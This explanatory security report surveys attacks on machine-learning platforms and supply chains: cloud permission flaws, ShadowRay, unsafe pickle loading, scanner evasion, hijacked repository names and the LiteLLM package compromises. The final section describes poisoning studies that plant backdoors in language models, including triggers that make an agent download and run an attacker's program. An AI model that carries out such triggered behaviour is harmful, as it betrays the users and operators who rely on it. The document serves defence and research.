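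Unit 42 also deployed a malicious model in its own test project, as an unwary data scientist might after downloading one from a public site. The account that served the model had read-only permissions, which were enough to copy the other models deployed in the project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Adapters are the extra weights that a customer's training adds to Google's base model. Google had disabled the export button for those models in its web console, but the files were in storage that the serving account could read. Google fixed both problems. Unit 42 advises keeping experimental models in a separate project from production ones, which limits the damage from any similar flaw.

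Just over a year later, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) described a way to reach the same service agent through Ray on Vertex AI, a service for spreading heavy computing work over many machines. An account with the "Vertex AI Viewer" role, which is supposed to be read-only, could open a Ray cluster's page in Google's console and click a link to an interactive shell with administrator rights on the cluster's main machine. From that shell, the researchers obtained the agent's access token, which let them read and write storage and BigQuery data. The agent's role also included permissions to act as other accounts, but the token's scope blocked their use.

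Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was working as intended, though it forwarded their report to its product team. For now, the two researchers advise finding everyone with the Viewer role and removing permissions on these clusters from people who don't need to compute on them. The 2024 fix evidently closed one way of reaching the agent but left the agent's broad access to data in place.

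Shparaga and Hasson found a second route through Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' AI agents. Someone with permission to update an agent could add code to one of its tools, wait for the agent to use the tool, and take the credentials of the agent's service account. That account could read the agent's chat sessions, stored memories, and files in the project's storage. In 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported similar default access. The team deployed a malicious agent and used it to gain read access to all the storage in the customer's project. The agent's token also had scopes for Gmail and Google Drive that customers could not edit, but by default the account lacked the separate permissions needed to open anyone's mail or files.

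After that report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the permissions the agent needs. This is good advice, but customers who never read the documentation will still have the default agent's broad permissions.

Google's position that the behavior is "working as intended" is easier to defend for Agent Engine than for Ray. Anyone who can update an agent can already run code in the project, so customers should grant that permission as carefully as permission to deploy software. With Ray, customers grant a role called Viewer and would not expect from its name that it needs the same care.

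Customers of Amazon's platform can create a related problem through the permissions they grant. A SageMaker notebook or training job runs under a role that its creator chooses. Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* explains that a person who can create notebooks or training jobs and assign a wide range of roles can choose a role more powerful than their own, then run code under it. Customers can prevent this by limiting each person to a short list of roles they may assign.

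### How well the defences hold

Short-lived credentials work best against careless leaks. The BigML key and the AWS keys in scenarios 4 and 5 were exposed in public code, and a key that expired within hours would almost certainly have been useless by the time anyone found it. Short lifetimes help less against phishing, because an hour is long enough to list the models, download one and upload a replacement, particularly with a tool that automates those steps. They hardly help against an attacker who controls a training machine, because the machine can request a new token whenever the old one expires.

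A web link can also serve as a short-lived credential. SageMaker generates a link to open a notebook, and according to AWS's documentation page *CreatePresignedNotebookInstanceUrl*, anyone with the link can use it without further permission. A customer can restrict these links to a list of network addresses, and the restriction applies to the first request and every later one. This would stop a thief working from outside the company's network, but not one who has taken over a data scientist's laptop.

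Separating roles helps more, provided the separation also applies to file permissions. A company could have different people train, review and approve models in SageMaker and still be vulnerable to scenario 6 because all of them can write to the same storage. It is safer for training jobs to save new models in one folder and for approved models to be kept in another, where only the automated release process can write. Data scientists lose only the ability to patch an approved model quickly, which the company probably didn't want them to have. Preventing theft also requires restricting who can read the approved files, which will cause more complaints because people have legitimate reasons to download a model.

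Hawkins recommends giving staff separate administrative accounts that they use only for machine-learning work. The bank's data scientist would read email with one account and open notebooks with another. This should make phishing less effective, but it would slow people down every day, and they may respond by saving the second password somewhere convenient.

The signature check that OpenSSF recommends would have stopped the replacement in scenario 6. A simpler option is to store the file's cryptographic hash in the registry entry, so that the approval covers the file's contents as well as its location. An attacker with read-only access to the registry can't change the hash, but one who can edit the registry can replace both the file and the hash. A signature made with a key kept elsewhere is therefore preferable.

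A signed hash can reveal only changes made after the hash was calculated. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in Google's Vertex AI software for Python that let an outsider receive a customer's model during upload. The outsider needed only the customer's project identifier, because the software sent files to a storage area with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. In Hadad's test, an automated function replaced the model 1.4 seconds after upload, and Google's service read the replacement about a second later. If a customer had calculated the hash from the stored file at that point, it would have certified the attacker's version. A hash taken on the data scientist's machine before the upload would have exposed the swap. Google completed its fix in version 1.148.0 of the software, in April 2026.

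Signing has no effect on scenario 3, where the attacker changes the training code. The company's own training job could produce a malicious model, which the company could then sign. A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, so it does little against an attacker who got in earlier. Signing doesn't hinder theft either, since a stolen model works just as well signed.

Logging comes last because it doesn't prevent attacks by itself, and because companies often haven't turned on the logs they need. AWS doesn't record reads and writes of individual S3 files by default, so the download and upload in scenario 6 may not be logged. Hawkins and Thompson tell Vertex AI customers to enable data access logs, and Hawkins gives extra settings that an MLflow server needs before its logs are useful. To find out whether it could detect scenario 6, a bank should first check that the upload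 produces a log entry.

### Whether detection rules have caught up

In January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson observed a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms. A detection rule is a saved search that runs over a company's logs and raises an alert when it finds a match. Security teams rely heavily on published rules because few have time to study every product their company uses.

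IBM filled some of the gap itself. Hawkins's slides list six published searches for Azure Machine Learning, covering the reconnaissance, theft and poisoning of both datasets and models, and three for SageMaker, covering model theft, model poisoning and malicious start-up scripts. For MLflow there are only simple text filters. One looks for MLOKit's name in the server's logs, so an attacker could evade it by changing the name, which is easy because the tool is open source.

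Security vendors followed with detection rules, mostly in 2026 and mostly for notebooks. Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Notebook Lifecycle Configuration With Suspicious Script Content* (2026), dated 29 June, targets scenario 4. It decodes the start-up script and searches it for signs of malicious code. Elastic also offers a broader rule that reports every change to such scripts. Another Elastic rule alerts when an account assigns a SageMaker role that it hasn't used in the past seven days. detection.fyi, a website that collects public rules, lists both.

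Other vendors' rules are less useful here. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AWS SageMaker notebook access* reports the first time an account opens a notebook, but rates the event "Informational", a severity that busy analysts tend to ignore. Datadog's *High volume of AWS Sagemaker notebooks created in a short period* triggers when one account creates more than ten notebooks within five minutes, which would catch someone stealing computing power but not a thief who downloads one model.

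The gap has therefore narrowed unevenly. Of all these rules, only IBM's searches look for someone copying or overwriting a stored model, the attack that does the most damage relative to the permission it needs. The slides list "detection engineer" among the jobs Hawkins does not do, so his searches are best treated as a starting point.

The SageMaker search for model poisoning matches only when one account at one network address performs all five actions within 24 hours. It would miss an attacker who spreads the work over two days, or who downloads with one stolen key and uploads with another. It would also miss an attacker who already knew the folder and didn't need to list the models.

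The other weakness is false alarms, since data scientists also list, download and upload models. Suppose the bank has 40 data scientists, and the normal work of each matches the pattern once every 20 working days. The rule then raises two false alerts a day, or about 500 a year. If a real attack happens once a year and the rule catches it, roughly one alert in 500 is genuine, so it would be reasonable for the analyst who closed the alert in the bank's exercise to assume it was false.

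Storing approved models separately allows a simpler alert. If only the release process may write to the approved folder, the bank can drop the five-action pattern and raise an alert whenever a person's account tries to upload anything there. The permissions should block the attempt anyway, and an honest data scientist would have little reason to make one, so alerts should be rare enough for an analyst to investigate them all.

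## Tools and model files that let outsiders run code

An attacker with a stolen login gets the permissions a company gave its staff, but some machine-learning tools require no login, and others run code contained in files the victim downloads. Researchers wrote many of these tools for small groups on private networks, where colleagues sent the requests to run programs and supplied the model files. Their designs still relied on trusted users and files after companies connected the tools to the internet and began loading files from strangers.

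Security researchers call the result remote code execution, because the attacker's program runs on the victim's machine and can use whatever is there.

### ShadowRay and its return

Ray is open-source software for spreading work over many machines. Google offers it on Vertex AI, and companies can also run it themselves. Users submit jobs through a web dashboard, and a job can be any program. Ray did not check who submitted a job, so an attacker who could connect to the dashboard could run any program.

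In late 2023, security researchers reported this gap and four other flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one. In March 2024, Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running programs, reported that attackers had been exploiting the gap for about seven months. Oligo named the flaw ShadowRay.

Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, or groups of linked machines. Most of those it reported already had cryptocurrency miners or programs that let the attackers run commands remotely. The job history showed that attackers had copied scrambled passwords from some machines. The attackers could also access database passwords and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe, though Oligo shows less evidence that they used these. Some tokens for Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, would have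 let them overwrite the owner's published models, so a break-in at one company could have spread to anyone who downloaded that company's models.

Oligo estimated that attackers might have compromised machines and computing power worth almost a billion dollars. The Record, a security news site, also reported the figure as the value of computing resources. Oligo put no value on the stolen data, so its report doesn't support Patel and colleagues' statement that the attackers took more than $1 billion worth of data in September 2023. That month is the date of the oldest trace of an attack. Even as a value for hardware, the estimate is rough. Oligo quotes a top price of $858,480 a year to rent one machine, and at that price fewer than 1,200 machines would account for the whole sum.

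Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run its users' code, so running code is a feature. In its documentation, Anyscale tells users to keep Ray on a controlled network. It accepted that it should eventually add an authorisation check, but said the work was complicated and might break existing installations.

The argument is reasonable but limited, and Ray's own deployment guide undermined it. Oligo found that the guide encouraged people to make the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network interfaces, including any that face the internet. A firewall also doesn't stop someone already inside the network. In an exercise that assumes a breach, a tester on any office laptop that can reach the dashboard could run programs on the whole cluster.

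The dispute also made open dashboards harder to find. CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, marks such entries as disputed, and many scanning tools skip disputed entries. A company with an open dashboard could therefore have scanned its network and received a clean result.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that a different group of attackers was using the same gap in November 2025 and may have started in September 2024. The group used Ray's own scheduler to start its program on every machine in a cluster. It held processor use to about 60% to avoid notice and shut down rival gangs' miners. Infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November, and by 10 November the group had moved to GitHub. It lost its GitHub repository on 17 November and opened another the same day.

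Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at "more than 230,000" in one place and "over 200,000" in another, up from a few thousand in 2024. Both are counts of exposed servers, not victims, and include some honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

Ray users initially had no fixed version to upgrade to, so they had to check their own network settings. Ray 2.52 later added a token check, but companies have to turn it on.

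### Servers that trusted their messages

An inference server is software that loads a trained model and uses it to answer queries. Large models run as several cooperating processes, often on several machines, and many servers use a library called ZeroMQ to pass messages between these processes. In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack opened each incoming message as a pickle. A pickle can run code when it is opened, and the connection required no login, so anyone who could send the server a message could take over the machine.

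Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to the next. SGLang's file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo calls the pattern ShadowMQ.

The fixes vary in strength. Meta switched to JSON and Modular to msgpack, formats that hold only data, so reading a hostile message doesn't run code. NVIDIA added an authentication code, computed with a secret key, to each message. This blocks outsiders who lack the key, but perhaps not an intruder who has stolen it from one of the machines. vLLM made a newer, safe engine the default, which doesn't protect companies that choose to keep the old one. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve had none.

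Severity scores were a poor guide to how soon to patch the Meta flaw. The Hacker News (2025) lists two, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. A company that patches the highest-scoring flaws first might have fixed it within a week or left it for months, depending on which score its software displayed.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to production inference servers. Plenty of other software uses ZeroMQ, so the total is a poor measure of how many AI systems were vulnerable. Oligo demonstrated the attack on two of the products but did not report criminals using it.

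NVIDIA's Triton, another inference server, had a longer chain of flaws. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes an attacker who has no account but can send requests to the server. An oversized request made Triton return an error message containing the name of a private area of its memory. Triton also lets users name a memory area for their inputs and outputs, to avoid sending large amounts of data over the network, but it didn't check that the area belonged to them. By supplying the leaked name, the attacker could read and change Triton's private memory. Wiz says this could lead to full control of the server.

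A tester who found only the error message would probably have rated it trivial. Wiz reported the chain in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix in August, in version 25.07. Users have to update both the server and its Python component. Wiz withheld the details of the last step, so readers can't check it. However, NVIDIA accepts in its entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) that the flaw might let an attacker run code. The same entry includes a note from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that it knew of no exploitation. CISA wrote the note two days after the disclosure, so it is weak evidence that nobody has exploited the flaw since.

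### Why loading a pickle file can run a program

The ShadowMQ servers received pickles as messages, but data scientists more often encounter pickles as model files. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object from a program's memory, and Python carries them out in order. Some are harmless, such as "make a list" or "add this number to it". Others make Python call a function from any library on the machine, with specified inputs. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, relies on these calls because a saved model can contain objects that only PyTorch's own functions can rebuild.

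An attacker adds an instruction to a model file that names a function for running system commands. Python calls that function while loading the file, just as it would call one of PyTorch's. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a working model, so testing the model's answers would not reveal the attack.

PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that permits only a short list of functions, and version 2.6 made it the default in early 2025. That April, researchers disclosed a flaw in earlier versions that let a crafted file run code even in restricted mode. Pluto Security notes that users had turned the mode on to prevent such attacks.

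Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, stores a model's numbers without any instructions to run. The file begins with a header that lists each block of numbers with its name, type, shape and position. The numbers follow, and the loader copies them into memory. The format cannot encode a function call, so a hostile file would have to exploit a bug in the loader to run code. The security company Trail of Bits audited the loader in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file do this.

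*PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that 15% of those would not load in a restricted mode. A data scientist who needs one of the models that won't load has an obvious reason to turn the restriction off.

### Code, templates and configuration files

To run a model, a program needs both the weights and a configuration file that describes the model's design. An unusual design may need its own code, and a chat model needs a template that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can use the configuration file, the code or the template even when the weights are in safetensors.

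Custom code shipped with a model is the clearest case. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, has a setting called "trust_remote_code", which is off by default. Turning it on lets the model's publisher run any Python program on the user's machine, as a malicious pickle file would.

Templates can contain small calculations as well as text. In 2024, a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a package for running models on ordinary computers, placed no limits on what the template stored in a model file could do. A crafted template could therefore run a program. The maintainers fixed this by processing templates in a restricted environment.

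Pluto Security found in early 2026 that a model's configuration file could make Transformers download and run an attacker's code even with "trust_remote_code" off. The attacker needed a free Hugging Face account and a victim who loaded the attacker's model. Transformers copied every field in the downloaded file into its own settings, including private ones that no outsider should control. One of these settings determined which program performed attention, a calculation at the centre of most language models. If its value looked like a Hugging Face repository name, Transformers fetched the code in that repository and ran it.

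Pluto says the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional "kernels" package installed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's range is more credible because Pluto identifies the change that introduced the flaw, but in either case the fix is to upgrade to 5.3.0 or later.

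Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during the six months before the fix. The "kernels" package had about 1.7 million downloads in that period, less than 1% as many. Downloads are a poor measure of how many machines have a package, since an automated system may download the same one hundreds of times a day. Still, far fewer people were probably at risk than the larger figure suggests. Pluto argues that the requirement "concentrated rather than reduced" the risk, because machines with valuable data and processors are more likely to have the package, but the requirement seems to have done both.

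Hugging Face released the fix within ten days of Pluto's report. The fix blocked the private field and a similar one, and made outside code of this kind subject to "trust_remote_code". Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted fields to a list of forbidden ones, and seems right, since developers can forbid a dangerous field only if they think of it in advance. In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, described another case of a configuration file overriding the same setting, this time for LightGlue, an image-matching model. Researchers also found flaws in dataset loaders that July.

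The release notes for the first fix mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of routine changes. The public CVE entry appeared 81 days after the release. Around then, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads, and many of the people downloading them had probably never heard of the problem.

### Malicious files on public sites and the scanners that miss them

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detection system that ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face. The system monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets, and found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,700, and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. By April 2025, Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had covered 1.41 million repositories and reported "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or roughly one in 27.

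The second rate is nearly 300 times the first. The studies overlap in what they scanned, so most of the difference probably comes from their definitions. A file can look suspicious because it calls an unusual function for a legitimate purpose. Neither rate is a good estimate of a data scientist's risk, because people don't choose models at random, and one popular malicious model can do more harm than 90 that nobody downloads.

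In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported a malicious repository that had reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Pluto. It contained a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. Downloads don't equal infections, because victims had to run a script themselves, and a publisher can easily inflate its own download count. The trending list still exposed many people to the repository before anyone removed it.

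Scanners usually look for pickle instructions that call known dangerous functions. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's pickle scanner had not flagged. Their publisher had compressed the files with an unusual method and deliberately corrupted the pickle at a point after the malicious instruction. The scanner failed on the corrupted file, but Python runs pickle instructions as it reads them, so it ran the malicious one before reaching the corrupted part.

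*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps more systematically. It found 22 ways that five machine-learning libraries load pickles, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. It also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of these. The researchers chose these attacks to evade scanners, so the figures don't show how many ordinary malicious files get through, but they do suggest that an attacker who tests a file against the popular scanners before uploading it will usually find a version that passes.

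Kellas and colleagues built a loader that works out which functions each machine-learning library needs and blocks all others. In tests, it rejected all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. That trade-off may be acceptable to a company that can choose another model, but probably not to a research group that needs a particular one.

### Abandoned repository names

A company can choose a safe model and later download a different one under the same name. Hugging Face identifies each model by its owner's name and the model's name, and programs use that pair to download it. Unit 42 showed in 2025 that when an owner deleted an account, someone else could register the owner's name and create a model with the same name as the old one. Programs that still used the old pair of names would then download the new owner's files.

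The attacker needs only a free account, because the program checks a name that its original owner no longer controls. If the owner moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so programs that use it keep working. The redirect stops once an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model, and users then get the attacker's files without seeing an error. Unit 42 registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still offered, and ran its own code on machines that served the models. Google then began checking its catalogue daily for models whose owners had disappeared.

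Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision, which Hugging Face identifies by a cryptographic hash. The newcomer's files won't match that hash, so the download fails. Keeping an internal copy also works, as long as nobody can overwrite it in storage the way IBM's testers did.

### Compromised packages

Models depend on ordinary software packages, and an attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package doesn't need to persuade anyone to use a malicious model. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs call hundreds of language models from different companies through one interface. Programs that use it often hold access keys for those companies' services. LiteLLM is downloaded about three million times a day, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026).

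Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the operators of the main public index of Python packages, says this exposed an access token and that malicious versions of LiteLLM then appeared on the index. The two versions, published on 24 March, collected passwords, keys and files and sent them to the attackers. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says the code could run even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

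Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack after a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machine. The security company Trend Micro thinks nobody would have noticed the attack without the bug. That is hard to prove, but nothing suggests that LiteLLM's own checks would have caught the attack soon.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, gives about 40 minutes. NHS Digital puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours later. A company checking its logs should assume the longer period, since searching two more hours of logs takes little extra work.

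The number of victims is even less certain. InfoQ reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, says the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines, over ten times the number of downloads. Several pipelines can use one download through a company's internal copy, but the larger figure is more likely a count of pipelines that could have received the malicious code.

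Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were not affected. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice quoting the company, attributes this to the image pinning its dependencies, which means listing the exact version of each package to install. A new release, malicious or not, isn't installed until somebody changes the list. After the incident, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks, and published a clean version on 30 March, according to its *Security Update* (2026).

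In May, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package as part of a campaign that hit more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript package index. LiteLLM was safe this time because, as it explained, its software contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs Mistral's package.

Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Contained* that attackers compromised LiteLLM's release process again on 21 October and published a malicious version to both PyPI and the Docker registry. They wrote this account the same day, while still investigating, so some of it may be wrong. If it is accurate, the rebuilt process lasted less than seven months, and Docker users, who had been safe in March, were also at risk.

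### What each defence fails to stop

The table compares four defences against these attacks. The last row covers models with hidden behaviour in their weights but no malicious code in their files.

| Attack | Scanning model files | Allowing only safetensors | Checking signatures | Loading in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle | Catches known patterns | Stops it | Fails if the company trusts the attacker's key | Limits the damage |
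| Configuration file that fetches code | Fails if the scanner checks only weights | Fails | Fails if the company trusts the attacker's key | Limits the damage |
| Reused repository name | Catches known malicious code | Stops pickles, but not altered weights | Stops it if the company requires the original owner's key | Limits code, but not altered weights |
| Compromised package | Fails | Fails | Depends on what the attacker controls | Helps only if the package can work without secrets |
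| Hidden behaviour in the weights | Fails | Fails | Fails if the publisher is responsible | Fails |

Scanning is worth doing because it takes little effort and catches careless attackers, but a clean result shouldn't count as permission to load a file on a machine with secrets. The scanner can also be a risk, as in the Trivy case, because it is software that often runs with access to the things it is supposed to protect. The scanning job needs its own account, with no token for publishing releases.

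For weights, allowing only safetensors is the most worthwhile of the four measures, because it removes the dangerous feature instead of trying to detect its misuse. The configuration flaws show that models can still be unsafe to load, but some companies will stop at this measure and assume they are safe.

The two attacks on LiteLLM show where signing helps. In March, the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI, according to Trend Micro. If that process had signed each release with a key the attackers couldn't reach, and users had refused unsigned versions, the malicious versions would not have installed. In October, the attackers reportedly controlled the release process itself, so signing would probably have helped no more than it does against altered training code.

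A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Pluto recommends loading models in one with no access to credentials and no outgoing network connection. This works even against undiscovered flaws, because the sandbox limits what a model file's code can do if it runs. But Wiz has reported two flaws in NVIDIA's software that let a program escape from a container, a common kind of sandbox. An escape is more dangerous for a service that loads models uploaded by its customers than for the bank, because other customers' data may be on the same machine.

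Sandboxing works better for a model than for a package like LiteLLM, which needs real access keys and a network connection to function. The bank could still limit LiteLLM's outgoing connections to a list of the AI companies the bank uses. That would have stopped the March malware from sending stolen keys to the attackers' server, but the bank would have to update the list whenever it added a supplier.

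For models, the bank could download an exact revision into a sandbox, convert the weights to safetensors there, and let only the converted file out. It would write the configuration itself or check it against a list of permitted fields. Its testers can test the sandbox with a harmless pickle that contacts an agreed address when it loads. If the address receives a connection, the sandbox has a route to the internet that the bank didn't know about.

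## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

A model can be in safetensors format, have a valid signature, load safely in a sandbox, and still misbehave because someone altered its training data. This attack, called data poisoning, requires no access to the model file or the training machines. The attacker changes some of the training examples, and the model learns from them when the developer trains it.

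### Three aims

Some attackers only want to make a model worse. Opponents of AI run a service called Poison Fountain, which feeds deliberately faulty text and code to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. An attacker could similarly degrade the bank's fraud model by randomly shuffling the labels in its training data. The bank would probably notice, because accuracy would fall on any test set the attacker hadn't altered.

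Other attackers want the model to make particular mistakes. The bank's testers changed labels so that the model would approve one kind of fraudulent payment, while its accuracy on all other payments could stay the same. Anyone who happened to test that kind of payment would still find the fault.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model makes the mistake only when the input contains a trigger. For nearly every ordinary input x, the attacker wants the model f to give the correct answer y, but to give an answer y* of the attacker's choice when the trigger t is added, so that f(x) = y and f(x + t) = y*. A backdoored fraud-detection model would catch as much fraud as before but approve any payment with a certain code in its reference field. Ordinary tests would miss this because none of the test payments contains the code.

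*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces backdoor attacks to BadNets, a 2019 attack on image classifiers. Later researchers used a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger, so searching the data for odd words isn't enough. With language models, the output the attacker wants can be a kind of behaviour, such as obeying harmful requests, instead of one fixed answer.

### Where an attacker can change the data

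| Place | Access it needs | Control that fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | A website, a comment form or an expired domain | The collector accepts whatever the address returns | Record hashes at collection and delay the use of recent edits |
| User feedback | One or more customer accounts | Ratings go straight into training | Limit how much any account can contribute |
| Labelling | A labeller's job or login | One person's label is final | Have a second person label a random sample |
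| Internal storage | A credential that can write to datasets | Too many accounts have that permission | Make access read-only and compare hashes before training |
| Fine-tuning sets | A place at a contractor that writes examples | Nobody reviews the contractor's work | Record who wrote each example and review samples |

Researchers have studied the public web more than any other source of poisoned training data. Many early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could do so.

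The first attack exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses and captions, from which each user downloads the images. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. The second attack exploits Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers train on. The snapshot process goes through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before its turn. Moderators usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the edit remains in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on two of the datasets and found none.

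Comment sections are a newer route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. They found comment systems on 3.4% of pages in a large public crawl. Software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of their test comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Together, these figures give a random page about a 0.13% chance of carrying a planted comment into the training data. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to visit roughly 190,000 random pages and post on the 6,300 or so that have comment sections. The attacker would probably need to visit more pages than this, because the estimate treats every comment section as open and ignores moderators. Online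 adverts also put outsiders' text on many pages, but they were useless for poisoning because the extraction software doesn't capture them.

People have already seeded the web in this way. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from anti-AI tools in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which developers build many training sets, and one in FineWeb, a finished training set. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material in Common Crawl from a network of pro-Kremlin websites. DFRLab thinks the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. A document's presence in a training set does not show that it affected a model.

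### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. On that measure large models looked fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model of any size. The researchers, from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

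The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 set-ups, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when each next token is hard to predict. They compared the model's continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

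The 250 documents hold about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The likely explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text in their training data.

The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was very simple. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it before the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive that training. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The figure of 250 includes only documents that reach the training set, so an attacker would usually have to publish many more.

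Souly and colleagues planted a more harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning set, which is usually private. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply such data, but that few people have studied how practical an attack through them would be.

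### Backdoors that survive later training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that three of four attacks survived later training when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. The attack that makes a model output gibberish survived even at 0.001%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without further effort from the attacker. With this trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command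 at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Prompts without a trigger almost never activated the backdoor.

At that rate, the poison came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents with the rare string, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That is a weak backdoor from ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study, so it would be a mistake to apply that study's figure of 250 to harmful actions in finished products. Graf and colleagues' estimate implies that an attacker who relied on comment sections would have to visit about 370 million pages to plant 500,000 documents. An attacker with other ways of getting text into the crawl might need much less effort.

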